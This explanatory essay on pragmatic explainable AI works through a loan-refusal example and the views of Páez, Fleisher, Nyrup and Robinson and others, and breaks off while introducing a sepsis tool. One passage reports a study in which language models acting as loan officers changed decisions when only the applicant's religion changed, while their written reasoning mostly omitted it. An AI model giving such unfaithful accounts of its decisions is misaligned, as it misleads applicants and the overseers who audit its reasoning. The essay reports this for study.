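# Pragmatic Explainable AI: How Much of a Model Its Users Need to Understand

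## What does it mean to explain an AI decision?

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of its problems come from machine learning. Developers choose a model's general design, learning procedure and training data, but the learning procedure sets the parameters, the numerical values that turn an input into an output. A model may have millions of them. Lenders use such models to approve credit, employers to filter job applicants, and courts to predict who will reoffend, so people who had no part in building a model often want to know why it produced a particular result.

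Supporters of pragmatic explainable AI hold that an explanation should give a particular person enough understanding for a particular purpose, and that this rarely requires explaining how the whole model works. The debate has no settled vocabulary. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found that some authors distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability" while others use the two words interchangeably.

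### One refusal, four questions

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan of £10,000. The bank's model takes in her income, existing debts, late payments, time in her current job, date of birth and address, and returns a risk score of 0.794 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank refuses every application that scores above 0.7, including hers. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) and *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) both work through a similar case, sorting the people around the model by role.

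The applicant is the decision subject, the person the model's owner makes the decision about. She wants to know why the bank refused her. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) says that someone in her position is also likely to ask whether she was treated fairly and what she could do differently to get a better result next time.

The loan officer has to act on the score, so he needs to know that 0.794 counts as high and whether he can rely on it in this case. Zednik points out that a clerk who types a date of birth in the wrong order may get a meaningless output. It therefore also helps the officer to know which entries affected the score, since a misspelled surname probably did no harm but a wrong date of birth might have.

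The developer treats the refusal as one data point about a system she has to maintain. She asks whether the model works as intended and, if not, which internal variables she must change.

The regulator may care little about this applicant. He wants to know whether the model has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. He can't tell this from a single refusal, so he needs to see the pattern of decisions across many applicants.

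In a case like this one, the developer is asking how the model computes its output, and she has to look inside the model to answer that. The applicant and the regulator are asking why the model gives the outputs it does. Zednik concludes that the answer to their question lies largely outside the model, in regularities in the world that the model has learned. One such regularity might be that people with debts of this size have often failed to repay. Someone can learn which regularity matters without learning how the model stores it.

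The four people also have conflicting interests. Tomsett and colleagues note that the lender may fear that an applicant who understands the model well will game it. The fear has some basis in ordinary credit scoring. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting a higher credit limit without spending more, which doesn't make them any more able to repay.

### Opaque models and transparency

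A model is opaque when a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) adopt two causes of opacity from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. The owner may keep the model secret, though the people who built it may understand it fully, or the model may be too complex for anyone to understand. The bank's model could well be opaque for both reasons.

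Opacity is relative to a person. Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik reads these as the steps or states that the person could cite to explain the output. The bank's developer can read every parameter and still be unable to say why this applicant scored 0.794, because the effect of each parameter depends on the others.

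Transparency is the degree to which a person can follow how the model itself works. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) divides it into three kinds, according to whether the person can follow the whole model, its parts or its training procedure.

Simulatability, the most demanding kind of transparency, requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. If the bank used a scorecard with six entries, each worth a fixed number of points, the loan officer could add up the applicant's score on paper. He could not do this in reasonable time with six hundred entries, although the arithmetic would be the same. Lipton concludes that no type of model is transparent by nature, because a long list of rules or a deep decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) may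 be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A tree can also be enormous while the path that any one applicant takes through it is short, so the officer might be able to trace this refusal without understanding the tree as a whole.

Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning a person can understand, such as "each late payment adds to the risk". A model is not decomposable if its inputs are obscure, such as a single figure that engineers calculated from a dozen account records. Even a readable parameter can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may link vaccination to higher or lower risk, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

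Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on data not yet seen. Deep neural networks have no such guarantee. The proof matters to a developer who must retrain the bank's model every year, but it seems of little use to the applicant.

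Models often have some of these properties without the others. A linear model's training is transparent, but the model may need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of a neural network, and its parts then no longer mean much to a reader. Researchers still use Lipton's scheme. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by the same three terms and caps the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable. However, it uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny, not that the training is understood.

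### Post hoc explanation

A post hoc explanation accounts for a model's output after the model is built, using either a separate method or text the model itself generates. It need not show how the model works. This appeals to banks because they can keep their most accurate model and explain its outputs afterwards. Lipton treats the distinction between transparency and post hoc explanation as useful but not absolute, since some post hoc methods are meant to uncover what individual parameters do.

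An explanation may concern one output or the whole model, and a good explanation of one can be a bad explanation of the other. "Your debts were too high for your income" may be correct for one applicant, but a regulator cannot learn from it how the model treats people born abroad. Similarly, "income matters most" can be true of the model overall but false of a particular refusal in which income hardly counted. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explanation that holds near one case is not evidence that the whole model is trustworthy or acceptable. They compare such explanations to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Engineers know these limits, but a refused applicant who is given a simplified account of a credit model usually does not know where that account fails.

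Four sorts of post hoc explanation come up constantly, and each would give the bank something different to show.

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. For the refused applicant, it might show that her debts raised the risk score most, her late payments raised it somewhat less, and her long employment lowered it.

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have produced a different output. The bank might tell her that the model would have scored her below 0.7 if she had owed £4,000 instead of £9,000.

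A surrogate model is a simple model built to imitate an opaque one, either for all inputs or only for those near a particular one. The bank might fit a small decision tree to its model's scores and find that the tree refuses nearly everyone who has both a recent late payment and debts above a third of their income.

An example-based explanation shows other cases instead of rules or scores. The loan officer might see the five past borrowers the model treats as most similar to this applicant, four of whom failed to repay.

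The way each method produces its result limits what a reader can validly infer from it, and no result is correct just because software produced it.

### Convincing, faithful and useful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly represents how the model behaves or computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and argue that researchers should measure the two separately. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps its reader achieve a goal. An explanation can have any one of these qualities without the others.

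*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a convincing explanation that is not faithful. The researchers had language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications and write out their reasoning. For each attribute under test, they produced two versions of an application that differed only in that attribute, and compared the decisions. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rejected one version of an application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning in both cases discussed the same debt-to-income ratio and did not give religion as a reason. It treated the ratio as an insurmountable problem when rejecting the application, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when approving it.

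A single pair like this proves little, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The results across all 2,500 applications are better evidence. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, the written reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. The effect is small, and for most applicants the financial reasons may have been accurate, if perhaps incomplete. But an applicant who read only her own refusal couldn't tell whether hers was one of the exceptions, because every figure in it could be correct either way.

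The opposite failure, an accurate explanation that its recipient can't use, is easier to produce. The bank could send the applicant a printout of every parameter in its model. The printout would be accurate, but she couldn't use it to work out whether to pay off a debt, correct an error or lodge a complaint. It might still be useful to the developer, who has software to analyse it.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to show what a model relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions as a result, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. A loan officer who only wants to catch bad scores could be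 content with such a system. But an applicant who suspects discrimination wants to find out what the decision actually depended on, so an explanation has to be faithful to be useful to her.

Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and will differ from what the model does on some inputs. They ask researchers to work out when an explanation is faithful enough for practical use on a given task or range of inputs.

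### The demand for a full explanation

The dispute is over whether an ordinary user is owed enough understanding to follow the model, or only as much as the decision at hand requires.

The UK House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (2018) made a much-quoted statement of the stronger demand. Its report, *AI in the UK*, called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". The committee accepted that this might mean delaying the use of deep neural networks for particular purposes until they could meet that standard. Under this rule, a bank could not deploy an accurate model whose decisions could not be explained.

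How strict the rule is depends on what "full" means, and the committee's other conclusions count against the strictest reading. It thought full technical transparency was difficult, and possibly impossible, for some systems then in use, and unhelpful in many cases. Witnesses had told it that access to source code will not necessarily reveal why a system made a given decision, and the statistician David Spiegelhalter had warned that telling "everybody everything" could be actively unhelpful. The committee reserved technical transparency for certain safety-critical uses, where it wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent models even if they were less accurate. For citizens and consumers, it generally preferred an explanation of the information and logic behind a decision. It also expected the right explanation to vary with the audience. The owner of a self-driving car who asks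 about a choice of route, for example, needs far less detail than an investigator after a crash. The committee left other bodies to set out in guidance how much a refused borrower would have to be told for an explanation to be "full".

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, place the Lords' sentence in an early, black-and-white phase of the debate. Critics at the time replied that a blanket requirement would favour simpler and less accurate models, which in medicine would mean more illness and death. Nyrup and Robinson object instead to the idea that a system is explainable or not in itself. On their account, whether the bank's model is explainable depends on who the explanation is for and what purpose it serves.

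## Why could an incomplete explanation be enough?

An explanation simplified for one person's purpose leaves a great deal out and often misdescribes some of what it includes. For example, the bank's small decision tree describes a calculation that the bank's model never performs. A loan officer could still come to understand the model from it. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the philosopher Páez (2019) argues that people regularly understand things through partly false descriptions, and that explainable AI should make use of this.

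### Explanation, truth and understanding

Many philosophers of science, following Carl Hempel, accept factivity, the requirement that everything stated in an explanation be true. Without this requirement, they would have to say that Ptolemy's astronomy explained the motions of the planets, or that phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, explained fire.

Páez then argues that nobody can meet this standard for an opaque model. To explain truthfully why the bank's model gave the applicant 0.794, someone would need access to either its inner workings or everything else that determined the score. A person can examine a deep neural network's training data, layout and all its weights (the parameters that set how strongly one unit affects the next) and still find no particular path that accounts for the decision. A true description of the network's general design and purpose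 is easy to give, but it does not explain this score.

Páez denies that understanding requires an explanation of this strict kind. If it did, nobody could understand an opaque model. Some philosophers hold that a person can understand something as long as the central claims about it are true, even if minor ones are false. Catherine Elgin goes further. She thinks science can't do without idealisations and models that are literally false, which she calls "felicitous falsehoods".

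The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. The man does not understand why his house burned down. Páez replies with the case of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a bridge collapse. Newtonian physics is also strictly false, yet it would be odd to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse. The difference seems to be how each error affects later reasoning. The homeowner will buy better locks instead of fixing the wiring, while the engineer's error is far too small to affect the next bridge.

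Páez therefore thinks the aim should be understanding that suits the user. A science student is supposed to work towards the explanations that experts use, but nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist. He complains that many researchers nevertheless build explanatory models for people like themselves. He also distinguishes understanding a model from trusting it, which means deciding to act on its output. Two loan officers who understand a model equally well may decide differently because a mistake would have less serious consequences for one of them.

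### True enough

A subway map is Páez's example of a useful falsehood. The map distorts the distances between stations and the routes of the tunnels, but it has to show the right lines, stations and intersections. A passenger can correctly infer from it that she must change trains once and get off at the fourth stop. She may misjudge whether two stations are within walking distance if she relies on the map.

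Elgin calls such a representation "true enough", meaning that people do not go wrong by treating the thing it represents as having the features it displays. In the passage that Páez quotes, she gives three ways a model can be true enough: it may be approximately true, false only in irrelevant respects, or false only in cases that nobody cares about. Whether any of these holds depends on the use, so a map that is true enough for a passenger can be dangerous for someone planning a new tunnel.

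Surrogate models can work in the same way. The person who builds a surrogate *M* for the bank's model *f* wants *M*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*), meaning that the two give nearly the same result for each application *x*. This condition concerns only the results. The bank's model might pass the applicant's entries through thousands of parameters, while the surrogate tree checks only whether she has a recent late payment and whether her debts exceed a third of her income. The tree is a false account of the model's calculation. But if it gives the same decision as the model for 96 of every 100 applicants, the loan officer can infer that an applicant with low debts and no recent late payment will very probably pass, and he will usually be right.

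But the figure of 96 could hide a serious problem. If all the disagreements involve self-employed people with irregular incomes, the tree may be true enough for salaried applicants but worthless for the self-employed. Mittelstadt and colleagues want users to know the limits of any approximation. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who sorted the properties of a scientific model into those known to match reality, those known not to match it, and those nobody has checked. Subway passengers generally know that the map's distances are wrong, but the loan officer probably doesn't know whether the cut-off at a third of income reflects something in the bank's model or only how the tree divides people.

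Páez accepts the point and says a surrogate needs three things: a good enough fit to the original, clear information about its limits, and a form that its intended users can follow. These requirements can conflict, because a closer fit will often require a larger tree, which is harder to follow. When he wrote, there was little evidence about which forms people find easiest. In one experiment he cites, people did better with decision tables than with trees or written rules on credit-scoring problems, but the only participants were 51 graduate business students. He also found that none of the methods in a large survey had been tested in a real experiment on how long people need to understand the result.

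Páez argues for using surrogates because they resemble scientific models, which are among the best means people have of understanding complicated things. Mittelstadt and colleagues see the same resemblance but conclude that researchers should turn to interactive explanations that help people question and contest decisions.

### Understanding as success in use

Once truth is no longer the test, we need another way to tell understanding from the mere feeling of it. In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez proposes success in using the system. He draws on the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who hold that understanding a thing means being able to say what would have happened under different conditions and how to change the outcome. Ylikoski adds that we judge someone's understanding by their performance, not by guessing at the picture in their head.

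This means researchers can test understanding. They could give the loan officer twenty applications he has not seen and ask him to predict the model's decisions. They could also ask him what would happen to the applicant's score if she halved her debts, then run the model to check his answer. Páez also counts the ability to repair, profit from or game a system as a sign of understanding.

Páez describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which participants had to identify the factor that decided a system's advice in a given situation, and to predict its advice in new situations. Those who saw only counterfactual explanations did no better on either task than those who saw no explanation. Those who saw rules got better at identifying the factor but not at predicting new advice. Páez uses the results to argue against counterfactual explanations, but they also count somewhat against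 his own proposal, because he recommends rule lists and decision trees, and the rules did not improve participants' predictions.

Better results alone can't be enough for understanding. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong. It would improve a loan officer's decisions, but he still couldn't say what would happen if an applicant owed less. Success here means drawing correct inferences about the model. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart (2025) also requires the person to have skills, which he distinguishes from abilities, and to be responsible for having them.

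Kuorikoski and Ylikoski still treat understanding as factive, because they require the inferences to be correct. Páez objects that we cannot verify many claims about what would have happened. This is a serious problem for claims about history or the climate, but much less so for claims about a computer model, because the bank can change an entry and run the model again. A pragmatist can therefore accept a surrogate that is false in detail and still require the user's conclusions about the model's outputs to be true.

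### The limits of relating inputs to outputs

Páez thinks a device can be helpful without providing enough understanding. He imagines someone who knows from the news that greenhouse gases are warming the earth, but nothing more about the subject. This person can name the cause but can't say what would happen if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano as large as Krakatoa erupted. Answering such questions takes some knowledge of how the atmosphere works. Páez concludes that understanding why one thing happened is a local form of understanding the system that produced it. Likewise, the loan officer cannot understand a refusal without some grasp of the model behind it.

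Páez supports this with a distinction from the psychology of explanation. Someone has a mechanistic understanding of an alarm clock if she knows that it beeps because a circuit has closed between the buzzer and the power source, and a functional understanding if she knows that it beeps because its owner wanted to wake at seven. Functional understanding seems to take less mental effort, and people readily extend it to new cases. In explainable AI, Páez associates it with methods that relate a model's inputs to its outputs without examining its internal workings, as many feature attribution methods do.

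Páez has two main objections to relying on such methods. One is that past reliability may not last. A credit model might learn, during years of low interest rates, that people with large mortgages nearly always repay. Its record will look excellent until rates rise, and the bank won't be able to see the problem coming from that record. Researchers call this kind of change dataset shift. Páez argues that people need some understanding of the model itself to be confident that it has learned patterns that will hold in new data.

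Relying only on a model's track record also makes it hard to assign blame. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant whose finances are obviously sound. If the bank knows only that the model has usually been right, an investigator cannot tell whether the fault lies in the training data, the design or a clerk's typing error. Páez thinks nobody can settle responsibility for a harmful and unexpected decision without understanding why the model made it. He makes an exception where little is at stake. The owner and users of a book or film recommender may reasonably be content with good recommendations, since looking for mechanisms wouldn't be worth the effort.

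These objections show that his pragmatism does not defend every post hoc method. They also create a difficulty for the surrogates he favours, because a developer can build a surrogate using only the original model's inputs and outputs. Páez says in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that simple surrogates include no information about the algorithm inside the original model or how a machine carries it out. A surrogate tree therefore does not provide a mechanistic understanding of a neural network either.

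The tree can also show how several entries combine across many applicants. This helps when the data change, because a loan officer who sees that the tree approves large mortgages without regard to interest rates can foresee trouble. It helps less with blame, since an unexpected decision may be one on which the tree and the model disagree. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* takes a different approach to understanding a system as a whole, urging researchers to use strategies from the life sciences to work out how the parts inside a network are organised. It calls the result "functional understanding", but there the phrase refers to what the internal parts do.

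### Can a model be too complex to explain?

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) reject the step that the rest of Páez's argument depends on. They hold that neural networks are already explainable in the ordinary scientific sense, however complex they are.

Their main illustration is Hempel's deductive model, in which an explanation is a valid argument for the thing being explained, with true premises that include at least one law. For example, a steel ball moves across a table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close to it. If we replace that law with a long list of more detailed laws that together imply it, the argument becomes harder to understand, but its conclusion still follows, so it is still an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues call this the indefeasibility of explanation and argue that it holds equally for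 explanations that cite statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms. Erasmus and Brunet later defended the same view for the unificationist account, in which explaining means bringing many phenomena under one scheme.

Erasmus and colleagues apply the idea to a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. It has 18 layers, and in clinical use its classifications matched those of experts 90% of the time. To explain why it put an image in a certain category, they would list the numbers that represent the image, every weight and connection in the network, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The classification follows from this list. They admit that such an explanation may be very hard to understand, but they argue that it is still an explanation. Their remedy is interpretation, which turns one explanation into another that people can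 follow more easily.

Páez replies that the thesis is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown, because every output has something that produced it. It is false if an explanation has to be a true description that someone can give. He gives two reasons for this. First, weights have no clear meaning in terms of the original inputs. In a linear model each input has a separate effect, but in a neural network the effect of changing one input depends on all the others. Second, nobody can verify the weights, because nobody has direct access to the hidden layers. He cites what computer scientists call the identifiability problem, which is that many different settings of the weights can fit the same data equally well. He argues that no one can therefore tell which of them produced the output.

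The second reason is mistaken. The weights of a trained network are numbers in a file, and the computer has to read them to produce any output. A developer with the file can print the weights, or change one and run the model again. The identifiability problem is that the same training data could have led to other weights, but there is still no doubt about which weights the bank installed. Chance events during training don't matter either, since they are over before the applicant applies, and Páez says elsewhere in the chapter that a trained model does not behave randomly. Some systems, such as language models, do choose among possible outputs partly at random, but a developer can record those choices too. An outsider may be unable to see the file, but that is because the owner keeps it secret, not because of anything about neural networks.

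His first reason still holds, because reading the weights does not tell a developer why this applicant scored 0.794. A true account exists, as Erasmus and colleagues say, but it may be millions of numbers long, and none of the people around the model can use it directly to draw the inferences they need.

Páez also objects that a list of weights contains no laws. Hempel required laws to be general, and the list contains only particular facts about one network. This is a fair point against calling the list a deductive explanation in Hempel's sense. But Páez remarks that philosophers now regard Hempel's models as museum pieces, so the objection matters little. The two sides are closer than their language suggests, since both think people need something simpler than the full list. They disagree about whether to call the full list an "explanation".

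A true account of the model is available, so the case for pragmatism therefore has to rest on human limits. This affects how much falsehood users should accept, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that the model would have scored her below 0.7 if she had owed £4,000 instead of £9,000. The bank can check this by changing that entry. If the new score is 0.65, the statement is true, although it leaves out nearly everything about the model. People are more tempted to use false descriptions when they want a short account that covers many cases, as the surrogate tree does. A bank that uses such a tree should be able to say what its users gain in exchange for the errors.

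### Surrogates as idealisations

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defends these short accounts against critics, including Cynthia Rudin, who suspect they are mere rationalisations. The critics point out that a surrogate computes something different from the original model and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher accepts both points but replies that they are equally true of good scientific models.

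One of his examples is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of an amount *n* of gas, where *R* is a constant. The law ignores interactions between molecules. A more complicated equation includes them, but the simple law is accurate enough in a wide range of conditions, and physicists know where it fails. Another example is a model of vampire bats, which feed regurgitated blood to bats that have failed to find a meal. To show how this habit could evolve, biologists treat it as a repeated game between two players in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are false of real bats, but they remove complications that would otherwise hide the long-term benefit of returning favours.

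Fleisher identifies three things that useful idealisations do. They make a model simple enough to follow, mark factors as unimportant by giving them an obviously false value such as zero, and direct attention to the patterns that interest the user. He finds all three in LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to an opaque model's outputs near one input. LIME directs attention, for example, by using only cases close to the original, and a loan applicant has more use for knowing the effect of a small rise in income than that of a complete change in her circumstances. Fleisher adds that an outright mistake can also make a model simpler, so these features are evidence of a good idealisation only when the model also predicts well.

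The comparison is least convincing for the values set to zero. A physicist knows that molecules interact and takes the zero to mean that the interactions can be ignored. An applicant who sees a zero beside her address may conclude that her address had no effect. That could be false, and if she suspects discrimination, she wants to know whether her address affected the decision. Fleisher himself holds that when a bank owes someone a justification, the reasons it gives must be true. For example, if the bank says that her income was too low, it must have based its decision on her income.

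A bank has one advantage over a physicist, because it can run its model on as many invented applications as it likes and measure where a surrogate goes wrong. Fleisher claims only that no objection in principle rules out current methods, not that they generally pass such checks. He notes that LIME and a rival method, SHAP, can disagree about which features mattered most to the same decision, and that some methods can be deliberately manipulated. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise observes that science has never required strict truth, and sets out to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

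Fleisher agrees with Páez that the purpose of explainable AI is understanding and that a partly false model can provide it. Unlike Páez, he calls what surrogates offer "explanations", because he defines an explanation as information about causal patterns, given to a particular audience. He also defends a method that works near a single input, whereas Páez, in his later work, favours surrogates for the whole model.

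### From the model to the world

The loan officer may also want to know whether people who have recently changed jobs really are more likely to default. Understanding the bank's model does not settle this question, because it is about borrowers. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to using an opaque model to understand what it makes predictions about is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the two, and that the model's opacity matters much less.

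She begins with a transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a board and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated, although the rule required no more than that modest share. The model shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences, but not that real segregation arose that way. Knowing whether Schelling used a checkerboard or a computer would not have helped settle that question. Researchers tested the idea on real populations only years later, and their results gave it limited support.

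Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

Another model, called Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical conditions from health records. It was more accurate than earlier methods but did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. Its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often patients were tested did not distinguish those who would develop it. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, not only on signs of disease. The model may suggest patterns worth investigating, but it cannot yet explain why a patient falls ill.

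The third network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it reached 91% accuracy in telling gay men from straight men. Its developers took the result as support for a theory that traces orientation to hormones before birth. Sullivan rejects the inference because the network was picking up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, among other things, so its high accuracy was very little evidence about the causes of orientation.

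Sullivan agrees with Páez that people can gain understanding without following every step of a model. She also shares his doubts that knowing only the inputs and outputs is enough. Schelling's model would explain nothing if all anyone knew was that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out. But she looks outside the model for most of what is missing, and this exposes a gap in his argument about changing data. A bank that understands its model may discover that the model treats short employment as a sign of risk. Even if the bank could follow every calculation the model makes, it would still need evidence about borrowers and the labour market to judge whether that pattern will survive a recession.

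## How much understanding does a particular decision need?

How much of a model someone needs to understand depends on who they are and what they mean to do with that understanding. A bank that wants to know whether its model will stay accurate in a recession needs evidence about borrowers, while an applicant deciding whether to pay off a debt needs to know how the model treats debt. Although both want to understand the same model, what is enough for one is of little use to the other.

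### Explainable to whom, and for what

Nyrup and Robinson build this into their definition of explainability. A system *P* is explainable by an explainer *S* to an audience *A*, in a context *C*, to the extent that *S* can give *A* information that lets *A* draw the inferences about *P* that *A* would need to achieve the purposes under discussion in *C*. *P* can also be a single prediction, and *S* can be a person or a program.

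The definition combines two ideas from philosophy. One is that explaining is an act of communication, which succeeds if an attentive audience would come to understand. The other is that understanding is the ability to draw relevant inferences, not just knowledge of facts.

The people discussing whether the system is explainable set the purpose, and the audience may not share that purpose. In Nyrup and Robinson's example, Mo says he understands his fridge, meaning that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it, meaning that he can't repair it, and wishes Jill were there. Whether Jill understands the fridge in this second sense depends on whether she could repair it, even if she doesn't want to.

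When someone claims that a system is or isn't explainable, Nyrup and Robinson suggest asking who has to understand it and why, which inferences those people must be able to draw, what information they need for that, and who should supply it. If the woman whose loan application the bank refused wants to reapply, she has to infer whether paying off £5,000 of debt would bring her score below 0.7. One sentence from the bank is enough for that. If she suspects discrimination, she has to infer whether a different address would have changed the result. The sentence about her debt doesn't help her do that, and she may want the answer from someone other than the bank.

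Zednik arrives at similar requirements by starting from people's roles. He borrows a scheme from the cognitive scientist David Marr, who divided the explanation of an information-processing system into several questions. A clerk at the bank mostly asks *what* the system does, meaning which output goes with which input. The applicant and the regulator ask *why*, and the developer asks *how*. The developer will rarely want a list of parameters, because she could correct the model's behaviour more easily if she found, say, that it had combined several entries into something like a category of "foolhardy" people. Engineers also ask *where* in the hardware a process runs, and an applicant might ask this too if she wants to know which country's laws protect her data.

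Someone's role is a good guide to what they usually want to know. Nyrup and Robinson prefer to start from purposes because people can disagree about what an audience *should* be able to do. A bank and a consumer group might agree on what most applicants ask for but disagree on what applicants should be able to find out.

Their definition also helps to identify why a system is not explainable. The system may be secret or complex, the two causes of opacity, or the audience may not know the technical vocabulary. Two further obstacles can remain even when the model is simple and public. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a system that predicts traffic jams at a junction from activity in a certain group of camera pixels. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, the rule means nothing to a traffic planner. If they show the turn-off onto a road that leads to the junction, she can see why the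 rule works and can guess that it will fail when roadworks divert the traffic. If they show a car park on the other side of the city, she knows what the prediction is based on but not why it should matter, and to find out she would need to learn more about the city's traffic rather than about the system.

### One model, three purposes

Nyrup and Robinson test their approach on a medical model that is about as transparent as a model can be. The model, from *Prognostication of chronic disorders of consciousness using brain functional networks* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2018), predicts whether patients left unconscious or barely conscious by a brain injury will have recovered consciousness a year or more later. It is linear and has nine input features. Five come from a brain scan, and the other four cover the patient's age, how long the condition has lasted and what caused it. The model multiplies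 each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts recovery if the total is 13.9 or more.

The researchers fitted the model to 63 patients and tested it on two other groups, one of 25 patients from the same Beijing hospital and one of 24 from a hospital in Guangzhou. It was right for 88% of the patients in each test group. The groups are small, and the figure is less impressive for Guangzhou, where 18 of the 24 patients did not recover, so predicting that nobody would recover would have been right 75% of the time. In the Beijing test group, the model wrongly predicted that two of the 12 patients who recovered would not. Such mistakes matter because a hospital or family may withdraw life support from a patient they do not expect to recover.

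Song and colleagues describe their model as interpretable. Nyrup and Robinson accept the facts behind this claim: the model is simple, its inputs mean something to a neuroscientist, and some of them fit earlier research. But they think there is no definite answer to whether the model is interpretable until someone names a purpose, and they reach different verdicts for three purposes.

Nyrup and Robinson judge the model highly explainable for further research. Its most informative feature is the connection between two brain regions, one in a network associated with inward-directed thought (the default mode network) and one in a network that supports active exploration of the outside world. In healthy people, activity in these regions tends to move in opposite directions, and the model gives a higher score to patients who still show this pattern. A researcher can compare this directly with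 other studies. Nyrup and Robinson add that a perfect fit with existing knowledge isn't always desirable in research, since scientists also use machine learning to find unexpected correlations.

The model is less explainable when a hospital has to decide whether to adopt it. Suppose a chief medical officer is considering it for patients who differ from the original ones in age, genetics and living conditions, and can't test it on them first. She needs to infer whether the same correlations will hold in her hospital, and she can't do that from the model's weights, even though she can read every one. Other studies have linked activity in the default mode network to many factors, including childhood poverty, meditation, antidepressants, inflammation and cognitive decline. Nobody knows whether such differences persist after a severe brain injury or how much they would affect the predictions.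 She can at least list the risks, so Nyrup and Robinson call the model partly explainable for this purpose. Song and colleagues themselves warn that other hospitals would have to calibrate their scanners and standardise their care before using it. A hospital that could wait would probably learn more from a local trial than from any explanation.

Nyrup and Robinson also find the model less than fully explainable for clinical reasoning, in which a doctor has to combine its prediction with other evidence. They imagine a blood test for an enzyme associated with recovery. The doctor needs to know how far the test and the model are independent. Suppose a patient has an even chance of recovery before either result. Favourable predictions are five times as common among patients who recover as among those who don't, and favourable blood tests are three times as common. If the two are independent within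 each group, favourable results on both raise the odds of recovery to 15 to 1, a probability of about 94%. But if the enzyme is just a product of the brain activity that the scan has already measured, the blood test adds no information, and the probability stays at about 83%, as it was after the favourable prediction alone.

Researchers could measure the overlap between any two kinds of evidence, but doctors use too many kinds to test every combination. Knowing the biology would help doctors judge which results are likely to overlap. Nyrup and Robinson think doctors also need practice with the model, because clinical judgement depends partly on skills that people learn only through experience.

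The model meets Lipton's strictest standard of transparency, since a doctor could work out its score on paper. It is still not explainable enough for two of the three purposes, because the doctors need to know more about brains, just as the bank needed evidence about borrowers.

### An opaque model that staff could use

Sepsis is an abnormal response to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe Sepsis Watch, a tool they helped to build and introduce at a Duke University hospital in North Carolina. A deep neural network recalculates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis every hour. A nurse checks the results on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor about every high-risk patient, and the doctor decides whether to treat.

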